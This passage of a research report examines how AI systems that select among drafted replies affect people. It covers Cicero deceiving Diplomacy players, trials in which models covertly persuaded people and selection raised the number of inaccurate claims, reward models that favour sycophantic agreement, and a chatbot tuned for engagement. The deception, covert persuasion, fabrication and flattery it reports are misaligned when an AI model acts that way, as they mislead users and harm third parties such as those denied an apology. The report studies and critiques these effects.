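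People lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to it as lies, or about 5%, compared with 2% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest this was because people believed Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge. People may therefore be less honest with an agent that doesn't retaliate, however it otherwise behaves.

The counts of broken commitments are also uncertain. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it missed nearly a third of the real ones. It can check a promise to make a particular move, but it can't detect a betrayed alliance. Cicero broke fewer commitments per message, but it wrote about twice as many messages per game as a person, so its opponents did not necessarily face many fewer broken promises over a game. The program flagged about 1.3 broken commitments per game for each copy of Cicero and 1.4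 for each person, counting commitments to all players, human or not.

The program counted persuasion as successful when a player made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. Cicero and people each attempted persuasion in roughly 8% of messages, but people succeeded about twice as often. Part of the gap could arise because Cicero favours moves that the recipient is already likely to make, and getting someone to do what they had already planned doesn't count as persuasion. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe its conversations as transactional, in contrast to the alliance building of top human players.

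These findings complicate the claim that Cicero is a deceiver. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, Cicero "learned to balance deception and honesty", and Park and colleagues, in their 2024 survey *AI Deception*, cite it as an AI system that learned to deceive. Cicero's design only partly supports the word "learned", because it bases each message on the move it plans to make. But a player whose ally promises support and then attacks has been misled, whether the ally lied or changed its plan without saying so. Wongkamjan and colleagues count both as deception, and by that standard Cicero did deceive people, though less often per message than people deceived each other.

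Wongkamjan and colleagues tested Cicero only with all its filters on, so their study can't show whether choosing among candidate messages made it more or less honest. The consistency filter should remove some false promises, but the value filter could also remove true warnings. To separate these effects, researchers would have to switch off one filter at a time in games against people and record the messages Cicero withheld as well as those it sent.

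## Randomised trials of replies selected to persuade

In a randomised trial, researchers can turn reply selection on for some people and off for others, which was not done in the Cicero games. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) predicted that selection would help AI persuade people, much as a politician with a team of speechwriters can pick the best speech. The largest known test of this idea is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), which measured how much selection changed people's political opinions and how accurate the selected replies were.

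### How the trial worked

The trial consisted of three studies. About 42,000 UK adults took part, some more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Each participant rated a policy before and after chatting with a language model. The rating was the average of three answers, each on a scale from 0 to 100, about how far the person supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (reverse-scored), and whether it would have good consequences. One policy was that the UK should reach net-zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

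Researchers instructed the model to persuade the person to support the policy without revealing that aim. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards, in percentage points.

The first study did not select among replies, but Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 of its conversations to fine-tune GPT-4o as the reward model that would score candidate replies. They cut each conversation off after every turn and trained the model to predict, from the conversation up to that point, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To prevent overfitting, they also trained it to predict the person's next message, the person's rating of the conversation, and whether the person would give the latest reply a thumbs-up.

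The reward model's score is therefore a prediction of how the conversation will end, learned from real people's responses rather than a simulated partner's. At each turn, the agent drafted 12 candidates in the second study and 20 in the third, and sent the one with the highest score.

### Selection compared with fine-tuning

The second study tested selection and fine-tuning, separately and together, on two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 405 billion parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned these models to imitate 9,270 conversations from the first study in which people had moved further towards the policy than their background and initial opinion would predict. The table shows the persuasive effect of each version.

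| Generator | Single draft | Best of 12 | Fine-tuned, single draft | Fine-tuned, best of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | 6.72 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | 7.81 | 9.93 |

Across both models, selection added 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75) to a baseline of 7.3, an increase of almost a third. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. The figures for selection are the same in the 2025 preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues and the version *Science* accepted.

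The paper's abstract states that "post-training" raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. That number matches the small model's rise from 5.93 to 8.97 points, which came from selection alone. Hackenburg and colleagues count selection as post-training because it requires a trained reward model, but the generator stayed the same.

The small model with selection was more persuasive than the large model without it, and about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive agents and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. They may be right, but only the generator was small in this experiment. The scorer was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI controls, and was trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

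The result also doesn't show that selection is generally better than training. How much a person's opinion changes depends on many things besides the agent's replies, so many of the conversations chosen for fine-tuning may have succeeded partly by luck. The reward model was also trained on unsuccessful conversations. A fairer comparison would use the same reward model for selection and for reinforcement learning. The Sotopia-RL experiments did this, and training produced the larger gain.

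### Smaller gains on commercial models

Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't fine-tune many of the commercial models, so they tested them only with and without selection.

| Model | Drafts per turn | Effect with a single draft | Effect with selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
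| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |

The estimated average effect of selection was −0.08 points in the second study and 0.80 points in the third. The combined estimate, which gives more weight to the more precise study, is 0.63. The two results don't necessarily conflict. The second study had only about 4,000 conversations with these models, compared with almost 18,000 in the third, and its confidence interval (−1.05 to 0.88) includes 0.80.

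If scores and true persuasiveness follow a bell curve, the expected gain from one round of selection is

gain = m_n · r · σ

where m_n is again the expected maximum of the draws, r is the correlation between the score and a draft's true persuasiveness, and σ is the standard deviation of true persuasiveness among the drafts. Going from 12 drafts to 20 raises m_n from 1.63 to 1.87, or about 15%. This is too little to turn no effect into a gain of 0.80 points.

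Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less than open ones because their σ was lower. The companies' own training may make a model's replies more consistent, which leaves the scorer with less to choose from. Another possibility is that r was lower because the scorer was worse at ranking drafts from models it hadn't seen in training. But more of the first study's conversations came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o than from any other model, and that version gained almost nothing in either test. Lack of variety therefore seems the better explanation, at least for that model.

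The design also limited the variety of drafts for every model. Each conversation used one of eight prompts, which told the model, for example, to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or present evidence. All the drafts in a conversation came from the same prompt, so the scorer could pick the best of 12 stories but couldn't choose a statistic instead. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore regard their result as a likely lower bound on what selection can do. An agent that selected across prompts would probably send more evidence-based replies, because the prompt to present evidence was the most persuasive. That prompt also made some models less accurate, so the loss of accuracy might grow along with the gain in persuasion.

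Giving the open models personal details, such as the person's age, party and initial opinion, helped mainly when the models also selected replies. The details added about 0.9 points with selection and 0.25 or less without it. In the third study, however, personal details helped the commercial models slightly more without selection, so the pattern may be due to chance.

### More claims and a smaller share of accurate ones

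Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract every checkable claim from the agents' conversations with people. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. On 198 messages, these results correlated with the average judgement of two professional fact-checkers at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy.

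With the open models, selection added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Both changes increase the number of inaccurate claims. For example, if an agent makes five claims per conversation and 75% are accurate, 1.25 are inaccurate. With selection, it would make 6.15 claims, of which about 1.7 would be inaccurate, roughly a third more than before.

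People who received selected replies also agreed more strongly that they had learned a lot, by 3.28 points on a 100-point scale. A developer who checked for harm using only this rating would have concluded that selection made the replies more informative and missed the drop in accuracy.

For the commercial models, selection had no statistically clear effect on either measure. In the third study, it added 0.32 claims and lowered the share of accurate ones by 0.30 points, and both changes could be due to chance.

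Hackenburg and colleagues argue that information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, is a key reason some agents persuade better than others. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion across the eight prompts, and information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all the conditions in the trial.

The extra claims seem to explain only part of selection's effect, though. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 more claims would add about 0.35 points, well short of the 2.32 that selection added. This estimate is rough because each claim may persuade more when an agent makes few of them, but fine-tuning also added 0.42 claims per conversation without a clear gain in persuasion. The reward model may have given higher scores to claims that would matter to a particular person, or to replies that best answered an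 objection, but the trial can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Whether inaccuracy caused the persuasion

The selected replies could be more persuasive because they contain more false claims, or false claims could just be more common in the kind of reply that persuades. In the second case, a developer could remove the false claims without making the replies much less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth, and compared it with the same model under the ordinary instruction to present evidence. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.51 points. Persuasion didn't rise, with an estimated drop of 0.73 points (confidence interval −1.74 to 0.28 for the change).

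This was a fairly weak test of lying, since about 73% of the model's claims were still accurate when it had permission to invent them. It is more informative about selection, which lowered accuracy by 2.22 points and raised persuasion by 2.32 points, while the instruction to fabricate lowered accuracy slightly more with no measurable gain in persuasion. The comparison is imperfect because the reward model may have picked unusually convincing false claims, whereas the fabricating model's claims were not selected this way.

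A comparison of all the trial's conditions also suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive, and in the third study they were significantly less persuasive.

Fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points without reducing persuasion. One likely reason is that many of the training conversations came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than either Llama model. Selecting replies for persuasion lowered accuracy, but if the effects of selection and fine-tuning add up, the agents with both were still about 2.7 points more accurate than the original models. They were also 2 to 3 points more persuasive.

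Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test filtering the drafts for accuracy, which would be a natural next step. Their results suggest that such a filter would reduce persuasion only slightly, provided it didn't also remove most of the drafts that make many claims.

### Prompts and models had larger effects on accuracy

The trial's most striking losses of accuracy came from the choice of prompt and model. In the table below, an asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

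| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Select among 12 drafts, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Select among 20 drafts, commercial models | +0.80 | −0.30* |
| Fine-tune on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26* | +4.89 |
| Tell Llama 405B to make up evidence | −0.73* | −2.51 |
| Tell GPT-4.5 to present evidence, third study | +5.02 | −9.85 |
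| Tell GPT-4o (March 2025) to present evidence | +3.53 | −16.18 |
| Use GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The two rows about presenting evidence compare that prompt with the average of the other seven. When prompted to present evidence, GPT-4o (March 2025) made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which only 62% were accurate. Under the other prompts, it made fewer than 10. The instruction asked for facts, studies and expert opinions, but did not encourage the model to invent them. A model that has to produce many facts in a short chat may run out of ones it can state reliably.

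Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, personal details and selection method. It was 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average condition, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, against 16%. These figures are a warning about agents built to persuade as much as possible, but they don't measure the effect of selection alone. Judging by the table, most of the drop in accuracy probably comes from the prompt and the model.

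### AI against expert human persuaders

A newer paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared how persuasive commercial models and several groups of human persuaders were in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers prompted the models to present information, used no reward model and did not choose among candidate replies. The results therefore show how persuasive prompted models are without selection, but can't show what selection would add.

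The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash bonuses. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In Diplomacy, Cicero had persuaded people only about half as often as other people did. But Diplomacy players have rival interests and can lose a lot by following bad advice, while participants in the opinion trials risked nothing by changing their minds.

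The experiments also tested information density more directly than the 2025 trial. In one condition, the researchers made the AI write messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about 90 seconds before each reply. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, so this doesn't prove that having fewer claims removed the advantage. In a separate analysis, however, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

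Participants were very poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, whereas in the 2025 trial they were sometimes associated with less persuasion. Neither set of experiments found that inaccurate claims were more persuasive than accurate ones.

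This helps explain how selection can reduce accuracy even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. A reward model trained on opinion change learns from people who can't tell which claims are false, so it is unlikely to score a reply lower for containing one. If the drafts with the most claims also tend to be the least accurate, selecting for persuasion will favour them.

In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI instructed to explain what donations achieve raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a non-political chat, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work that found that effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and that dense information was less effective at getting people to take political action. A reward model trained to predict opinions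 might therefore choose the wrong replies for an agent meant to get people to act.

### Trust and lasting relations

Both sets of experiments measured how one conversation affected a stranger's opinion. They measured the agent's goal completion well, because participants reported their own opinions instead of a model guessing them. But a change of opinion isn't a gain or a loss for the person, so joint outcome has no clear value here. In the 2025 trial, the researchers assigned policies at random from a politically balanced list, so moving towards the assigned policy doesn't mean moving towards a better-informed view.

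The participants also had no later dealings with the agent, so it lost nothing if they discovered that a claim was false. Unlike Ravi, who can ask the landlord, a participant who has heard a false statistic about housing will probably never check it. A reward model trained on such conversations can't learn that a lie might damage the agent's credibility later.

Participants in the 2025 trial rated whether they enjoyed the conversation, felt understood, learned a lot and heard strong arguments. These ratings reflect first impressions. People can rate a misleading conversation highly if they don't know that some of its claims are false. The ratings also don't measure whether someone would ask the same agent for advice again or share something private with it.

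In the first 2025 study, a follow-up survey found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month, but that study used no selection. Participants in the 2026 study answered a follow-up survey after five to ten months. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither follow-up shows whether the extra 2.32 points from selection last as long as the rest of the effect.

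Hackenburg and colleagues note that much persuasion takes place between people who already know each other, such as friends, or doctors and their patients. AI may be more persuasive than a stranger without being more persuasive than someone the listener already trusts. The effects of selecting persuasive replies may also differ in an ongoing relationship. An agent that talks to the same person every day has more opportunities to persuade them, but over time the person can also find out which of its claims were wrong.

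## Selecting the reply that raters prefer

The persuasion trials used a scorer that predicted changes of opinion. Reward models more often predict which of two replies a person would prefer, and people tend to like hearing that they are right. Choosing replies by predicted preference can therefore favour sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them.

A good reply to a correct claim confirms it, so agreement alone isn't sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A reply can also flatter someone while contradicting them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something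 wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you".

### How a reward model learns to favour agreement

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of replies to the same message, with a label for the one a rater preferred. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the rater's choice depends on the difference between the two replies' scores, r:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

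If raters choose a flattering reply over a blunt correction 75% of the time, training pushes the flattering reply's score about 1.10 above the correction's. Raters might choose it because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that shared mistaken beliefs matter most when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies.

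In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters favor replies that match the user's beliefs. They used 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters chose. However, no feature changed the probability that they chose a reply by more than about six percentage points, and they also favored truthful replies.

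Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, used a language model to grade about 64,000 comparisons from three datasets. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the other reply did, minus how often it agreed less.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
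| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In two of the datasets, raters rewarded agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, which is roughly what a developer would want. A reward model could still learn the simpler rule that agreement is good and apply it to false claims. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people ask a question and compare two models' answers, the pattern was the opposite, and raters rewarded agreement most when a moral claim was invalid. This fits the conjecture about people rating replies to their own messages. But the HH-RLHF crowdworkers also rated as if they had written the requests, and they rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims only slightly. The rating instructions and the mix of users probably matter too.

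A prompted judge can acquire the same bias from its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. They trained a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 3B, with scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppressing them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so a kindly worded instruction doesn't always increase inappropriate agreement.

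### More drafts can bring more flattery or less

Suppose Dana asks a chatbot whether it was all right to tell Ravi that the landlord wanted the rota left as it was. The chatbot writes flattery 40% of the time ("You were right to protect your free time"), a blunt correction 50% ("No, you lied to him") and a tactful correction 10% ("It's fair to want your free time, but Ravi should hear the real reason"). Raters prefer the flattery to the blunt correction 75% of the time, and they prefer the tactful correction to the flattery just as often. If the flattery scores 0, the blunt correction scores −1.10 and the tactful one 1.10.

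| Drafts, n | Flattery | Blunt correction | Tactful correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 59% | 6% | 34% |
| 16 | 19% | 0% | 81% |
| 32 | 3% | 0% | 97% |

With four drafts, selection mostly replaces blunt corrections with flattery. With 16, the batch usually contains a tactful correction, which scores higher than either. If the chatbot never wrote tactful corrections and 60% of its drafts were blunt, flattery would be selected 87% of the time with four drafts and over 99.9% of the time with 16. Selection also exaggerates the raters' preference, because the scorer always ranks flattery above the blunt correction, even though a quarter of raters would choose the correction.

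Shapira and colleagues prove the general rule. If A is 1 for a reply that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for any other, and F is the reply's percentile in the scorer's ranking, best-of-n changes the share of endorsing replies by

n · Cov(A, F^(n−1))

The covariance is calculated over the generator's ordinary drafts, and for large n it depends almost entirely on the highest-ranked ones. In Dana's case, corrections score on average 0.73 below the flattery, but selection from a large enough batch still favours correction.

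In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested best-of-n on models that are now several generations old. For each prompt, they drew 32 drafts from a version of Anthropic's Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used two scorers to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. The first scorer was the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The second was the same reward model with an exchange added to the start of its input, in which the user asked for truthful replies and the assistant agreed to give them.

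The tests covered three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy is judging an argument more favourably because the user likes it. Answer sycophancy is changing a factual answer to suit the user's guess, and mimicry is repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

When the ordinary scorer chose the reply, answer and mimicry sycophancy were lower than with a random draft, and both fell further as the number of drafts grew. But this scorer consistently picked more sycophantic replies than the truth-prompted scorer did from the same drafts, so it was passing over more truthful replies.

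Feedback and mimicry sycophancy both rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning with the same reward model, although mimicry had fallen under selection. This difference can't be attributed to the method alone, because the two tests used different generators and prompts. The model was also already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

A more demanding test used 266 misconceptions and a generator instructed to defend them convincingly. Picking the best of 4,096 drafts with the Claude 2 reward model reduced sycophancy overall, but about 75% of the selected replies still endorsed the error on the hardest misconceptions, the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. With a perfect scorer, about 25% would still have endorsed it, presumably because none of the drafts corrected the error in those cases.

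The reward model scored a flattering reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattery, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattery higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably on hard misconceptions. The comparison somewhat favoured flattery, because each flattering reply was the best of 4,096 drafts, while the corrections were not selected this way.

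### Newer tests of the scorer and the generator

Shapira and colleagues studied the question again in 2026, using public reward models. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models scored the endorsing replies higher on average.

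They then ran best-of-n with a different generator. The share of sycophantic replies rose with n on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher, and fell on the others. This is partly expected, since they had grouped the prompts by the reward model's scores. But the grouping came from another model's drafts, so a developer could use a similar test to find risky prompts before switching selection on. The result also qualifies the 2023 finding, because sycophancy can fall on average while users with certain misconceptions receive more of it.

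The drafts may flatter the user even before scoring. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after the next stage, preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

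This doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Other language models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had probably learned from preferences themselves. In all three model families, the preferred replies in the training data also aligned more strongly than the rejected ones with the direction Yang and colleagues associate with sycophancy. But their results suggest that changing the scorer may not be enough. If 80% of a generator's drafts flatter the user, all four drafts in a batch will do so about 41% of the time, even if they are independent, and then no scorer can choose a draft that corrects the user.

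Personal information can make the drafts even more agreeable. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A reply-selection system that remembers its users could therefore have worse drafts to choose from.

### What flattering replies do to people

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed bad behaviour. They used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on whether they were in the wrong. Voters had judged against the poster in all 2,000, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes one post by someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and criticised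 the park, while the top human commenter pointed out that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit voters had judged the person in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the voters. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

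The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the conflict | Rated quality of reply | Would return to the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
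| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

All these effects were statistically significant. People also trusted the flattering adviser more. Repair meant apologising, taking the initiative to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

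The 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* covered two experiments with 1,604 people, and the journal version covers three. Neither a warmer tone nor labelling the adviser as an AI significantly changed how sycophantic advice affected participants' sense of being right or their willingness to repair the conflict. Participants did rate advice lower when it was labelled as AI.

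One likely reason for the effect is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and gave less attention to their point of view. This matters for reply selection because the person who goes without an apology isn't in the conversation. If Dana's chatbot tells her she was right, she may rate the reply highly even though much of the harm falls on Ravi. A reward model trained on users' ratings has no data from people in his position.

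The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from flattery discouraging repair rather than criticism encouraging it. In the live chats, nobody voted on who had been in the wrong. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, so a lower willingness to repair may not always have been harmful. The main outcomes were intentions reported straight after the chat, and people may not have acted on them.

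### From selection to harm

Cheng and colleagues varied the content of the replies, not how an agent selected them. Researchers have therefore tested the two steps from reply selection to social harm separately. The experiments by Sharma and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues show that preference scores can select flattery in some situations, and those by Cheng and colleagues show what flattery does to people. No experiment described here randomly assigned some users to an agent with preference-based selection and then measured whether users repaired their conflicts.

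The first link matters as much as the second. Suppose selection turned 10% of critical chats into flattering ones. By a rough calculation from the live-chat effect of −0.49, average willingness to repair would fall by about 0.05 points on the seven-point scale. If selection instead picked more tactful corrections, as in Dana's example with 16 drafts, willingness might rise.

The higher quality ratings could also create a feedback loop. If developers train the next reward model on ratings like those in the table, it will learn to score flattery highly. People are also more willing to return, which gives companies another reason to keep the flattery, even if they don't use engagement as a score.

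OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back on 28 April because the model had become too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The case shows that users' immediate reactions can push a widely used model towards flattery during training. It doesn't show what selecting among drafts would have done, because the update changed the model itself.

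### Scoring against flattery

Preference scores also have benefits. Sharma and colleagues note that human feedback can improve the quality of assistants' replies. People's ratings also helped make LaMDA's replies safer and more sensible. A developer who stopped using such scores could lose those gains. Penalising all agreement would be a poor replacement, because users are often right.

The truth-prompted scorer in Sharma and colleagues' experiment is probably the simplest alternative. It used the same reward model and the same drafts, and changed only the reward model's prompt. Its help is limited on the hardest misconceptions, though, because prompting for truth can't correct the reward model's own factual errors.

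Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. For reinforcement learning, they calculate the smallest penalty that keeps such replies from becoming more common than before training:

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

Here β sets how strongly training optimises for the score, m₁ is the average of exp(β · score) among endorsing replies, and m₀ is the same average among correcting replies. With the scores in Dana's example, λ is 0.25 at β = 1. At β = 2 it is zero, because training favours the tactful correction so strongly that flattery becomes less common even without a penalty.

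In best-of-n, a penalty matters only if it changes the ranking. Subtracting 0.25 from the flattery's score would leave it ahead of the blunt correction, so the agent would send the same replies. A penalty of 1.2 would put it last. With four drafts, Dana would then receive flattery only 3% of the time, the blunt correction 63% of the time, and the tactful one still only 34% of the time. To send her the tactful correction more often, the agent needs more drafts or a generator that writes tactful corrections more often.

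Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score. The method requires detecting that the user's belief is false and that the reply endorses it. Endorsement can be hard to detect when a reply merely leaves out an objection, and selection can favour the replies that the detector misses, as it can with safety filters.

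*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the Bayesian truth serum to avoid relying on raters' approval. Under this scoring rule, each member of a group gives an answer and predicts the others' answers. Under the paper's assumptions, when the group is large, a truthful response gets a higher reward on average than one that repeats the user's view. This doesn't guarantee that training will produce a truthful model.

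Developers can also change whose preferences they collect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters, and a balance between claims that deserve agreement and claims that need correction. Community Alignment was built to study diverse values, with raters recruited in five countries. Its raters had a weaker overall preference for agreement than those in the other two datasets, and they slightly disfavored agreement with invalid moral claims. The datasets also differed in their questions and replies, so a fair test would have several groups, including people who did not help write the original messages, rate the same replies.

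## A commercial chatbot that selected replies for engagement

A company that runs a chatbot can record how users react to each reply, so it doesn't have to pay raters to compare replies. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used such records to select replies on Chai, an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The chatbots were from an earlier generation, but the study tested best-of-n on the app's own users, compared several ways of scoring replies from the same generator, and checked whether users came back a month later.

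### Labels taken from behaviour

The generator was a version of GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Training GPT-J on ordinary dialogue instead had made its replies bland. The reward model was much smaller, usually a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It read the end of the conversation, including the candidate reply, and predicted how the user would react.

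Irvine and colleagues trained it on labels from users' behaviour. Under the continuation label, a reply succeeded if the user sent at least K more messages. Under the no-retry label, it succeeded if the user didn't press the button to get a different reply. A joint label required both. Suppose a chat has five chatbot replies and the user retries the second. With K = 2, the continuation label marks the first three as successes, because at least two user messages follow each, and the last two as failures. The joint label also marks the second as a failure.

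Users' behaviour supplies far more labels than their ratings do. Chai Research, the company behind the app, says in an undated blog post that it served over 70 million replies a day. Users retried about 20% of them, edited 3% and rated 1%, which gave about 14 million retries a day but only 700,000 ratings. The dataset in the 2023 paper contains 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply.

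These labels contain systematic errors. If a user has a pleasant chat, says good night and leaves, the continuation label marks the chatbot's last replies as failures. Users who didn't pay could send only 70 messages a day, so some chats ended because of the limit rather than the reply. The continuation label can also count an irritating reply as a success if the user stays to complain.

### Longer chats and returning users

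In the live tests, the chatbot drafted four candidates at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. The researchers randomly assigned users to a version with a reward model or to the same chatbot without one. Most tests lasted about twelve hours and measured the average length of a chat. The main comparison ran for 30 days on separate groups of new users and also measured retention, the share of users who were active on a given day after their first chat. The table shows each version's change relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

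| What the reward model predicts | Average chat length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The score that lengthened chats the most raised retention the least. The no-retry score, which was based on predicted retries, hardly lengthened chats but raised retention about twice as much. If the margins are standard errors, which the paper doesn't specify, these two retention figures differ by about two standard errors. The retention difference between the no-retry score and the joint score could easily be due to chance.

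Chai Research calls retention its main goal, but it used chat length as a stand-in because a retention test takes a month and a bad version can drive users away in the meantime. Irvine and colleagues normally ran a retention test only if a new reward model had lengthened chats more than the previous best. Under that rule, the no-retry score would probably never have reached a retention test.

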